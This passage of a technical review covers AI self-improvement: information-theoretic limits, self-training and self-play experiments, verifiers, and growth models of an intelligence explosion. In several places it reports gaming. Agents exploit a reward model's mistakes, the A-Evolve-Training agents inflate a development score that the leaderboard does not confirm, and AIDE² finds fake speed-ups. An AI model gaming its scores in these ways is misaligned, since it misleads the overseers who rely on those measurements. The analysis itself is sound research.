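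Epiplexity also varied widely across real datasets. With a budget of 6 × 10^18 operations, web text had the most, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. The high epiplexity of text may help explain why models trained on it can do so many other things, although epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, not whether that structure is useful for a given task.

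The proven results are weaker than the experimental ones. Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, but the growth they guarantee is only proportional to the logarithm of the data's length, which is about 30 for a billion bits. The much larger values in their experiments depend on particular networks and training methods, and a better method might find a shorter model that predicts equally well. Finzi and colleagues also think there is no fixed limit on how far a learner's model can exceed the program that generated its data, but they haven't proved this.

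### Information within a budget

Zenil and colleagues take a more conservative approach in the revised version of their paper on self-improvement. They define accessible information as the information relevant to a task that a learner can get within a budget. The budget limits how much the learner can inspect and which procedures it can run. Ordinary mutual information remains the upper bound, and better methods only bring the learner closer to it.

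The product of two 300-digit primes determines the primes, so it contains complete information about them. Almost none of that information is accessible with little computation, but all of it becomes accessible with enough. In Zenil and colleagues' terms, factoring the number reveals information that was already there, while Finzi and colleagues would describe the information as partly created by computation. The two groups agree about what the computer can do. For a self-improving program, accessible information has the advantage of being tied to a task, but the methods for measuring epiplexity are more developed.

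### A counterexample that anyone could check

In mathematics, the definitions can settle a question long before anyone finds the answer. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map reverses the original.

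On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample. As Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports, he had used the AI model Claude Fable 5 to work on the problem. With u = 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

u³z + y²u(1 + 3u)

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(1 + 3u)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this in a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

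In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao says brute force would be highly unlikely to find such a map. Its polynomials have degree up to seven, and three general polynomials of that degree in three variables have 360 coefficients. Even if each coefficient had to be a whole number from −12 to 12, there would be about 10^503 maps to try. Tao explains the counterexample with a simpler idea. If a cubic polynomial is the product of factors A, B and C, it can be written as A times BC, B times AC or C times AB. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic, and the map is a disguised version of this multiplication.

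A short program that tried every map in order would eventually have found a counterexample, so measured by K, the discovery added almost no information to the definitions. The counterexample is also shallow by Bennett's measure at significance levels well above 800 bits, because a program can simply contain its formulas, which take up about 100 characters, or 800 bits. Finding those 800 bits was still hard enough that mathematicians had failed for 87 years.

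The answer required no new observation of the world, but the process was not a closed loop. Claude Fable had learned from human mathematics, and Ramos and colleagues report that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, prompted the question.

### Facts that no calculation can supply

Antunes and colleagues begin their paper on computational depth with a remark by Levin: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime." More computing time helps only if the answer follows from information the program already has.

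People can't always tell which facts follow from information they already have. Given the laws of motion and accurate present positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon, a program can calculate the date of an eclipse in 585 BC without any historical record. Much of the data that people have already collected probably has consequences that nobody has worked out, and a program could learn these without new measurements. But a program can't work out whether clouds hid the eclipse from a particular town, or who won the 1972 chess championship, without some record or physical trace of what happened.

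## How much must come from outside the system

A weather record and a proof checker are both outside inputs, but the record contains a fact that no calculation could supply, while another program could in principle calculate anything the checker reports about a proof. Proofs about closed loops often leave out this difference. The equation for model collapse, for example, represents everything from outside as a single number, its share of the training data.

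### What counts as outside

Definitions also differ on where a system's boundary lies. Under the strict definition, a program that consults an outside proof checker has an open loop. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, calls a system closed if nothing enters or leaves it, but the system may contain a proof checker as well as the learning agent. An outside observer judges the agent's performance but cannot report back. The same theorem-proving program can therefore be open under the strict definition and closed under Schaul's.

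No language model has developed without outside input, because all of them learned from text that people wrote. Even AlphaZero started with the rules of the game. It is more useful to ask what information each input can provide and what it leaves undetermined.

| Input | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data | Facts about the world that no calculation could supply | Anything nobody recorded |
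| Experiments | Answers to questions the system chooses | Which questions are worth asking |
| Proof checker or code interpreter | Whether a proof is valid, or what a program does | Whether the theorem or program is useful |
| Fixed rules | Everything that follows from them, given enough computation | Anything they don't determine |
| Human-written objective | Which results count as better | How to achieve them |
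| Another model | What it learned from its own data | Errors that both models share |

A program can store rules, a checker and an objective from the start. Consulting them a billion times then adds almost no information, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. Data and experiments, however, can keep adding information for as long as the system runs.

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that systems use to judge their own improvements, from formal verifiers such as proof checkers down to a model's evaluation of its own work. They observe that the strongest demonstrated improvements come from systems that use signals near the top of this ranking.

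### How selection adds information

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs meant to sort a list, and 100 are correct. A researcher runs each program on a few lists and compares the output with the known answer. All the correct programs pass, and so do 18 of the 900 faulty ones. If a successor learns to write programs like the 118 that passed, about 85 per cent of its programs will be correct, up from 10 per cent.

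The model wrote all of these programs, but the data-processing inequality doesn't rule out the improvement, because the test results also depend on the tests. The uncertainty about whether a given program is correct is about 0.47 bits before the test, and the result removes about 0.40 bits. This information reaches the successor because most of the faulty programs are missing from its training data. If none of the 1,000 programs had been correct, the tests could not have produced a correct one.

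The interpreter contributes less if the model also writes the tests. Suppose the model wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year. It writes a calendar program with this mistake, and a test that expects 1900 to have a 29 February. The program passes even though the interpreter runs it correctly, because only the test specifies what the program should do, and the test contains the same mistake.

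### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul argues that an agent in a closed system can master "any desired capability" under three conditions. The agent needs informative feedback that stays aligned with what the observer wants. Its experience must cover everything the observer cares about. It also needs enough memory and computing power, though Schaul expects this limit to be temporary if computing power keeps growing exponentially.

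His example is a closed system that contains the proof checker Lean and a list of theorems and conjectures. The agent earns a point for each new proof of a statement on the list, and can add its own lemmas to a second list. It may gradually learn to break hard theorems into reusable lemmas and eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when he wrote.

The feedback in this example is unusually good. Lean rejects invalid proofs, and the agent can't collect points by proving trivial statements such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3, because they aren't on the list. Schaul acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty. He thinks no current method of training language models provides good enough feedback for a closed system that works in ordinary language. Predicting the next word keeps a model close to real text, but doesn't match what people want from it. Human preferences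 do match, but collecting them opens the system. A reward model trained on stored preferences closes it again, but the agent can learn to exploit that model's mistakes, and nothing inside the closed system can correct them.

The claim about "any desired capability" is true only if the feedback is allowed to contain whatever the capability requires. Suppose the observer wants the agent to name past chess champions. Aligned feedback would have to reward the right names, so whoever built the system would have to put them in. With theorems, a system can use a short proof checker to learn far more than the checker contains, because proofs are easier to check than to find. Schaul's conditions therefore specify what a closed system needs, but not how much of it people must supply in advance.

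Schaul proposes many narrow "language games", each with its own scoring rule, and a "meta-critic" that drops games that do more harm than good. This may be easier than designing one perfect score. But he accepts that an agent that invents and chooses its own games has no well-defined feedback for doing so. His position paper reports no experiments.

### The gap between generating and checking

A model can also check its own work. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much this helps with a quantity they call the generation–verification gap:

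gap(f, g) = J(f after selection by g) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that checks them, and J is the average score. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Suppose the model answers 10 per cent of questions correctly. When it checks its answers, it approves 90 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it keeps 90 right and 270 wrong. The share of right answers rises from 10 to 25 per cent, so the gap is 15 percentage points.

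If a new model trains on the selected answers, its improvement satisfies

J(new model) − J(f) ≥ gap(f, g) − ε

where ε is the difference between the new model's score and that of the selected answers. If ε is 2 points, the new model gains at least 13. This bound follows almost directly from the definitions, so the size of the gap has to come from experiments.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from models of many sizes. On school mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap with almost any method of checking, even though they solved some of the problems. In larger models, the gap, measured as a share of the remaining room for improvement, grew with training compute, at least with the more stable checking methods.

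The gap also depended on the task. On 3,610 trivia questions, it was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, including one with 72 billion parameters that got 41 per cent right, probably because a model that has never learned a date has little to check its guess against. On 288 small Sudoku puzzles, the same 72-billion-parameter model solved 9 per cent and gained 17 points from selection, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing. The smaller models couldn't reliably check a completed Sudoku, even though this is easy in theory.

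If the checker in the example kept approving 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, every round would triple the odds of a right answer, raising accuracy from 10 per cent to 25, 50, 75 and then 90. In practice, training removes the errors the checker can detect and leaves mostly those it misses. When Song and colleagues repeated the process with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of size. Some of the first round's improvement in the two smallest models came from putting answers in the required format.

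The models' answers also became less varied. The models were more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts, but less likely to solve it within many. Suppose a model solves each of three problems in 40 per cent of its attempts. After training, it always solves two of them and never the third. Its accuracy on one attempt rises from 40 to 67 per cent, but its chance of solving a randomly chosen problem within ten attempts falls from 99 to 67 per cent. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a 2024 report of this "self-improvement reversal", in which first-attempt accuracy rose while variety and performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem declined.

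### What sharpening can extract

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that self-training can't create information, but argue that it can make knowledge already in the model easier to use. They call this sharpening. A model that picks the likeliest word at each step can miss its own likeliest answer. Suppose its answer starts with "A" 60 per cent of the time and "B" 40 per cent. After "A", ten endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 6 per cent. After "B" there is only one ending, so that answer has a probability of 40 per cent. The model picks "A" first because it is the likelier word, and so ends up with a 6 per cent answer.

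Sharpening trains the model to give its likeliest complete answer directly. The difficulty depends on how often that answer appears when the model answers at random. Huang and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient

C = the average over questions of 1 / (probability of the likeliest answer)

If the likeliest answer always has a probability of 1 per cent, C is 100. They prove that in the worst case, a method that samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to

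C × log|Π| / ε²

apart from a logarithmic factor. The goal here is for the new model to give the old model's likeliest answer more than half the time, on all but a fraction ε of questions. |Π| is the number of models the method has to choose from. A simple method comes close to this minimum. It draws many answers to each question, keeps the likeliest and trains on those. Huang and colleagues also describe methods that need fewer samples, for example by adjusting the number of samples to the question.

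In their experiments across seven models and six tasks, choosing the likeliest of 50 sampled answers often beat choosing word by word. But the theorems concern the likeliest answer, which may be wrong. If a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia 60 per cent of the time and Canberra 40 per cent, sharpening will teach it to always say Sydney.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to repeated rounds. In each round, the model scores n pairs of its own answers by how probable it finds them and trains on the scores. The new model does the scoring in the next round. Fu and colleagues first prove that one round can be unreliable. In hard cases, the new model gives its own most likely answer no more than half the time on at least about a √(κ log|Π| / n) fraction of questions, where κ is the coverage coefficient of the starting model.

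They then prove an upper bound for T rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, the fraction of questions on which the final model gives its likeliest answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most proportional to

1/(γδ√n) × [ 1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here c is the lowest probability that any version of the model gives to its most likely answer, and γ measures the margin between that answer and the second most likely one. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that self-rewarding "robustly overcomes poor initialization".

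The bound supports this less than it seems to. Because c also covers the starting model, κ can't exceed 1/c, so the second term is never larger than the first. With n = 10,000, c = 0.01 and κ = 100, the sum in the brackets is 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three, and it never falls below 10. Rounds after the first can at most halve the bound. The guarantee also covers only how sure the model becomes of its own answer, so a model that is certain about Sydney would meet it.

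### Gains that rise and then reverse

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) normally rewards a model for answers that match a known solution. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) examines methods in which the rewards come from the model itself. Some reward confident answers, and others reward answers that agree with most of the model's other attempts. The paper argues that all of these methods sharpen the model's initial preferences.

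In experiments by He and colleagues, performance rose at first and later fell with every method. When it fell depended mainly on the model's initial preferences and how well its confidence matched correctness. Adjusting the training method didn't prevent the collapse, but using a small training set did, even when all the initial preferences were wrong. Performance also kept improving when the reward came from checking answers to problems that are easier to check than to solve, although the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

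R-Zero trains without human-written problems. A proposer model sets problems, a solver model answers each one several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The proposer is rewarded most when the solver is about 50 per cent confident, which keeps the problems challenging but also makes the most common answer less dependable. If five out of ten attempts give the same wrong answer and the rest are scattered, the solver will learn the wrong answer. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that R-Zero's developers saw performance peak early and then decline.

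Absolute Zero uses a code interpreter to avoid wrong answers. In one of its tasks, the model writes a Python program and an input, the interpreter runs the program, and the model tries to predict the output. But running a program doesn't show whether the problem is worth solving, and the model tended to write trivial programs that return their input unchanged.

Liu, Qi and colleagues explain such plateaus with epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues' measure of learnable structure. A program that returns its input has almost no structure to learn, while the output of a very complicated program may look random to the solver. Useful problems lie between these extremes, and the range shifts as the solver improves. Liu, Qi and colleagues recommend improving the proposer along with the solver, giving the system more computing capacity and letting it look for outside information. They argue that a system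 with no data or a fixed dataset is "fundamentally bounded by finite information". That bound matters less in mathematics, where more computation alone can lead to new results.

### Checking the problems as well as the answers

Absolute Zero uses the interpreter both to reject unusable problems and to mark answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these jobs. They used a 4-billion-parameter language model as both proposer and solver, and started it with 32 Python problems. When they turned on the problem check, the interpreter ran each proposed program twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times.

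The solver earned reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts at the same problem. The proposer earned more for problems the solver got wrong, judged against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tiny programming language whose programs always output one whole number. The table gives the solver's accuracy on test problems. Before training, it was about 14 per cent in Python and 53 per cent in the tiny language.

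| Proposer judged by | Solver judged by | Python, check on | Python, check off | Tiny language, check on | Tiny language, check off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| True output | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Its own claim | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |
| Its own claim | True output | Not tested | 0.6% | Not tested | 58% |

With the check on, the solver learned Python almost as well from agreement as from the true outputs. A likely explanation is sharpening, since the right answer may also be the one the model gives most often when a program has one clear output. The gains in the tiny language are less certain because the test had only 150 problems, so chance could easily shift a score by four points.

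With the check off, rewarding agreement reinforced the solver's errors. In Python, the solver's attempts agreed almost perfectly within about 200 training steps, but almost none were correct. The reward was then at its maximum, so it provided no signal for changing the solver. Judging the proposer by the true output sped this up. Pu and colleagues think this was because the proposer then wrote cleaner problems, on which the solver's attempts agreed more easily.

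Even rewards based on the true output failed in Python without the check, because the proposer produced programs whose output could change between runs. For example, Python may print a set of words in a different order each time. This can't happen in the tiny language, and solvers judged by the true output there stayed close to where they started.

Pu and colleagues then let through a fraction of the rejected programs, using agreement as the solver's reward. When 5 per cent got through, the difference between agreement and accuracy on the training problems rose from 16 to 44 points, but test accuracy barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65 per cent when 20 per cent of the rejected programs got through, but fell to 0.4 per cent when 40 per cent did. Even then, a broader average that included easier and less closely related tasks was slightly above its starting level, so a developer who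 looked only at the average would have missed the collapse.

A 5 per cent leak did more damage when it started after 150 steps with the strict check. By step 450, accuracy was 42 per cent, compared with 67 per cent without the leak. It's unclear why a later leak would be worse, and the difference may partly reflect variation between runs.

The strict check prevented collapse, but the model still stopped improving at about step 440. It had learned quickly for about 160 steps and more slowly after that. By step 440, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's problems were entering the training pool. The runs lasted at most 700 steps, so they don't show whether the check prevents the later decline that He and colleagues found with self-generated rewards or only delays it.

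### A development score that stopped being useful

A-Evolve-Training, the autonomous training system in Chen and colleagues' survey, received its outside signal from a competition leaderboard. In *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), AI agents trained a model to solve a set of logic puzzles. People prepared the initial code, data and evaluation. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from copies of this workspace. Seven tried different changes to the data or training, and one ran the original method to measure random variation. A supervising agent then compared the results and rewrote the instructions for the next round.

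| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the agents raised the score on equation puzzles, the weakest category, from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, which raised the overall development score to a record. The leaderboard score barely changed. When the agents gave equations less weight in training, the development score for equations fell, but the leaderboard score didn't. The supervising agent therefore asked for changes that might lower the development score while raising the leaderboard score. The final model came eighth out of about 4,000 entries, and the best human entry scored 0.87.

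Shi and colleagues consider this a discovery, because the system "changed what counted as evidence". The supervising agent found the problem without human help, but people had told it what to look for. Its permanent instructions, which it couldn't edit, made the leaderboard authoritative and required it to compare the two scores.

This correction needed very little outside information. A two-digit score carries less than seven bits, so even 100 submissions would have supplied fewer than 700 bits. The last step from 0.85 to 0.86 could be chance, since the researchers ran the whole process only once and scores varied between runs of the same method. A system that optimised the leaderboard score for much longer might learn to exploit it, just as the agents had exploited the development score.

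### The least outside signal that is known to work

None of these studies proves a general minimum. When the problems are fixed and only the marking is unreliable, the requirement can be low. Pu and colleagues cite a theorem by Ali Rad and others about noisy verifiers, which depends on

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

In this model, learning goes in the wrong direction only when J falls below zero, so a verifier just has to be better than chance. Another study they cite found that a verifier with up to 15 per cent of its labels wrong still gave most of the benefit of a perfect one.

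Systems that write their own problems seem to need a more reliable signal. Pu and colleagues apply the same formula to their check on problems. The check accepted every valid program, so a 40 per cent leak gives J = 0.6. That is far above zero, yet the solver collapsed, because the bad problems led the proposer to write more bad problems. In this experiment the limit was between a 20 and a 40 per cent leak, but it may differ for other models and tasks.

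A system needs less outside information to avoid collapse than to keep improving. Zenil and colleagues proved that the outside share of training data can shrink towards zero without leaving lasting errors, but their theorem concerns matching an existing source, not surpassing it. AlphaZero needed only the rules of the game to surpass the best programs, because each stronger opponent created new problems to solve. To learn facts about the world, a system needs at least as much outside information as the facts contain. For tasks such as literary translation, nobody has a set of rules that defines a better result, so the minimum outside signal needed to keep improving is unknown.

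## Whether gains compound

A program with a good verifier can keep improving, but its improvements may come more and more slowly. A gain compounds if it raises the rate or size of later gains. The speed a compiler gains by compiling itself is a one-time gain, because it does not make the next gain easier to find. An intelligence explosion like the one Good described requires gains to compound strongly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding more.

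### A growth equation

The simplest model of this is

dI/dt = I^r

where I is the system's intelligence, or its ability to do AI research, and dI/dt is the speed at which it rises. The exponent r gives the response of progress to intelligence: a 1 per cent rise in I makes progress about r per cent faster. If r is 0, progress continues at the same speed however capable the system becomes.

Dividing both sides by I^r and integrating gives the solutions in the table, with I starting at 1. The units of time are arbitrary.

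| r | I at time t | First doubling takes | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 18.7 |
| 1 | e^t | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.001 |

When r is 2, the doubling times add up to 1, so I passes every finite level before t = 1. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is 0.5, gains still compound in a weak sense, because a more capable system adds more per year, but each doubling takes about 41 per cent longer than the last.

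Economists split r into parts that they can try to estimate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a model in which AI systems do all the research and their hardware stays fixed. Doubling the efficiency of the software then doubles the number of AI researchers the hardware can run. The exponent is

r = 1 + λ − β

Doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1 because some researchers duplicate each other's work. Doubling efficiency also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2 and the percentage growth rate rises. If β is 0.8, r is 0.8 and the rate falls.

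Theorems about information do not determine r. The multiplying programs that fit Mahoney's definition can raise their scores linearly or exponentially from version to version while gaining the same few bits of complexity. Computability theory determines whether a program exists that can solve a given problem, but r depends on how long a system takes to find that program. Physical limits imply that growth must end, but they do not determine how it proceeds before then.

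The value of r also depends on the scale used to measure I. If I grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so the same progress has r = 1 on one scale and r = 0 on the other. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, which means exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. If a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm, but other changes of scale can remove a divergence. For example, as a program's average time between errors goes to infinity, its share of correct answers rises only to 100 per cent.

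### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked what return a system gets when it invests its thinking in becoming better at thinking. He illustrated the question with k, the average number of neutrons that result from each neutron in a nuclear reactor. A reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

In the first reactor, in 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from decaying fission products. If they had all come at once, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The speed of growth therefore depends on the time between generations as well as on the return.

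In the "intelligence fizzle", one of three positions Yudkowsky described on k for intelligence, k is below 1. For many search problems, each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing, so a system that invests w units of work in itself gets back only log(w). If it reinvests that, it gets log(w + log(w)). With a million units and natural logarithms, the first return is about 13.8, and reinvesting it raises the return by about 0.000014.

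This calculation treats the return as a one-time gain. If log(w) is instead the work the system does each day, w and the daily output both keep growing. But starting from a million units and reinvesting everything, the system would need about 100 million years to double its daily output. A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement of the paper doubted that the formula used consistent units of cognitive work.

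If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up an economy that already grows exponentially, and no single system contributes much of the total. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. Yudkowsky defended the third position, in which k is well above 1 and reinvestment is fast. His evidence was that evolution did not need exponentially more time to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans than from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. People have also never been able to reinvest their discoveries in faster neurons or larger brains, as an AI could.

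Yudkowsky called the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". Selection for intelligence may have become stronger over time, and a step that is easy for evolution may be hard for an engineer. Some of the human advantage over chimpanzees may also be a one-time gain from the ability to accumulate knowledge across generations. He therefore presented the size of k as an open problem, and proposed that each side write down its curve of returns so that historical evidence could rule some out.

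### Hall's estimate of the growth rate

Hall had already estimated the growth rate in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009). He assumed that about 30,000 people worked in fields related to AI and that they improved AI as fast as Moore's law improved computer chips. On these assumptions, each person contributed growth of about 0.002 per cent a year. A human-level AI working alone would do no better, so Hall concluded that it should take a job as an accountant and buy new hardware with its salary.

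For an upper bound, Hall imagined all 30,000 researchers resigning in favour of AI copies and using their salaries to pay for the servers. Falling hardware prices would let the same money run more copies each year, and better software would add about as much again. After a decade the copies would do the work of about 5 billion people. Hall gave the growth rate as about 300 per cent a year, but his totals imply about 230 per cent, since the workforce multiplies by about 3.3 each year.

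The bound holds only if extra researchers do not speed up research. Hall kept the growth rate constant while the workforce grew by a factor of more than 100,000. If every human equivalent still contributed 0.002 per cent a year, the growth rate would rise in proportion to their number, so the equation would have r = 2 and the model would diverge after about 20 months. The same starting figures can therefore lead to steady exponential growth or an explosion, depending on whether the growth rate stays constant, which Hall assumed without testing.

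### Feedback that takes time

Continuous equations leave out the time it takes to build each new system. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described a case that depends on this time. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI researchers who run on the computers do all the work. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

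*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that improvement in separate rounds diverges in finite time if and only if the rounds' durations add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Suppose a score A becomes A + A² in each round. Starting from 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If every round takes six months, the score is finite at every date. But a score that rises by only 1 per round diverges within a year if the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before.

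The time per round cannot shrink to zero if rounds include training a model or building a chip factory. The paper therefore presents a plausible path in which growth accelerates as machines replace human researchers, continues at a faster exponential rate, and finally levels off. Even monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 per cent would not necessarily lead to a divergence. Measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without a strong assumption about the equation, because the outcome depends on what happens later.

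### Conditions that rule out runaway growth

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, looked for conditions that an AI company or regulator could check. If capability always grows at least as fast as a × I^p with p above 1, it diverges no later than

T = I₀^(1−p) / (a(p − 1))

where I₀ is the starting capability. With I₀ = 1 and a = 0.1 per year, the limit is 10 years for p = 2, 20 years for p = 1.5 and 100 years for p = 1.1. If p is at most 1 and a stays bounded, capability never diverges in finite time.

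The condition on a matters because a growing supply of chips and power could raise a, while a limit on electricity could keep it bounded. If every unit of improvement takes some minimum amount of computation, a data centre with a fixed power supply can improve a system only at a limited rate. Jafari and colleagues also find that reinvested profits lead to divergence only if returns are more than proportional to capital, and only above a critical level.

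Companies can measure power, bandwidth and benchmark results, but they have to estimate the exponent p from the slope of a fitted curve, which depends on the scale used to score capability. Suppose capability grows exponentially, so p is 1, and someone adds 10 to every score. When the original score is 10, the new one is 20, and a 1 per cent rise in the new score is a 2 per cent rise in the original. The speed of improvement is proportional to the original score, so it also rises by 2 per cent, and the estimated exponent is 2. Benchmark indices usually have an arbitrary zero point, so an estimated exponent above 1 may result only from where the zero was set.

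Another difficulty is that capability cannot go to infinity on the paper's own scale, whatever the exponent. The scale measures how far a model's errors have fallen towards their lowest possible level on a fixed set of benchmarks. A model whose errors are typically twice that minimum can gain only about 0.69 units before reaching the end of the scale.

### Gain, hardening and delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, returns to the comparison with a chain reaction. His model covers a whole research organisation, including its people and computers, and defines a reproduction number

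R = χa / σ

The gain, a, is how strongly better AI could raise the productivity of later research. The closure, χ, is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment. The hardening, σ, is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, and its effects die away if R is below 1.

Burtsev measures capability by the logarithm of the factor by which efficiency on a fixed set of research tasks has increased. If the terms are constant and there is no delay, this efficiency follows the growth equation with r = 1 + χa − σ, so R is above 1 exactly when r is. More money or computing power can speed up research without changing R, so fast progress does not prove that gains are compounding.

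The model also includes a delay, τ, before an improvement helps with further research. However much research an organisation does, a small lead can grow by at most a factor of R in each period of length τ. If R = 2 and τ is six months, the lead can grow by at most a factor of four per year.

Burtsev's scenarios use a capability scale on which 0 is the present level and 1 is the limit of the current approach to AI. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broadly human-level ability, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Closure rises with capability, but hardening does too, so R peaks and then falls. The table gives his results, with the values of R that his formula implies.

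| Gain a | R at the start | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Weak feedback can bring superintelligence much sooner without causing an explosion. With a gain of 0.5, R never comes near 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than with no feedback.

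These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev had no direct measurements of the gain, the closure or the hardening. He set the baseline speed to match expert surveys that put AGI at around 2050, and chose a six-month delay because he considered it plausible.

He also shows that organisations can compound one another's gains. Suppose each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 by itself, and improvements at either one add 0.5 through their effect on the other. The pair has a combined R of 1.2, but a laboratory that measured only its own feedback would find 0.7.

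### Programs that have improved AI systems

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini language models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to choose among them. It found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the operation 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

AlphaEvolve thus improved the training of the models it runs on, but this was only one cycle of self-improvement. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent. Its developers said the gains were moderate and the feedback took months. To demonstrate compounding, they would have to show that the savings led to a Gemini model that helped AlphaEvolve find further savings more easily.

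The Darwin Gödel Machine, which provides a longer record, improved from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, an average gain of less than half a percentage point per round. In a run on a second programming benchmark, Polyglot, it went from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The SWE-bench scores rose in irregular steps, with no clear sign that later generations improved faster. A score capped at 100 per cent is also a poor test of acceleration, because the last problems may be much harder than the first.

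The better evidence for compounding is that when the original agent did all the rewriting, the score reached only about 40 per cent. The improved agents therefore seem to have been better at producing improvements as well as at solving problems. But the underlying language model never changed, and the experiment cannot show whether the advantage would keep growing.

In July 2026 the company Weco announced AIDE², in which one agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code and produced a version that beat one engineers had refined for two years. The technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, notes that Weco claimed only the first of three levels of self-improvement. Some of the speed-ups AIDE² found were fake. The result shows how quickly an agent can find available improvements, but not whether those improvements made further ones easier to find.

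### Can more researchers make up for limited computing power?

AI systems that could do the work of millions of researchers might still have to wait for experiments to run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from past data that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. That argument is much weaker if research needs computing power and labour in fixed proportions.

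In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution, s, between computing power and researchers. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the laboratories' mix of the two changed with their relative prices. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, a laboratory uses about s per cent more computing power per researcher.

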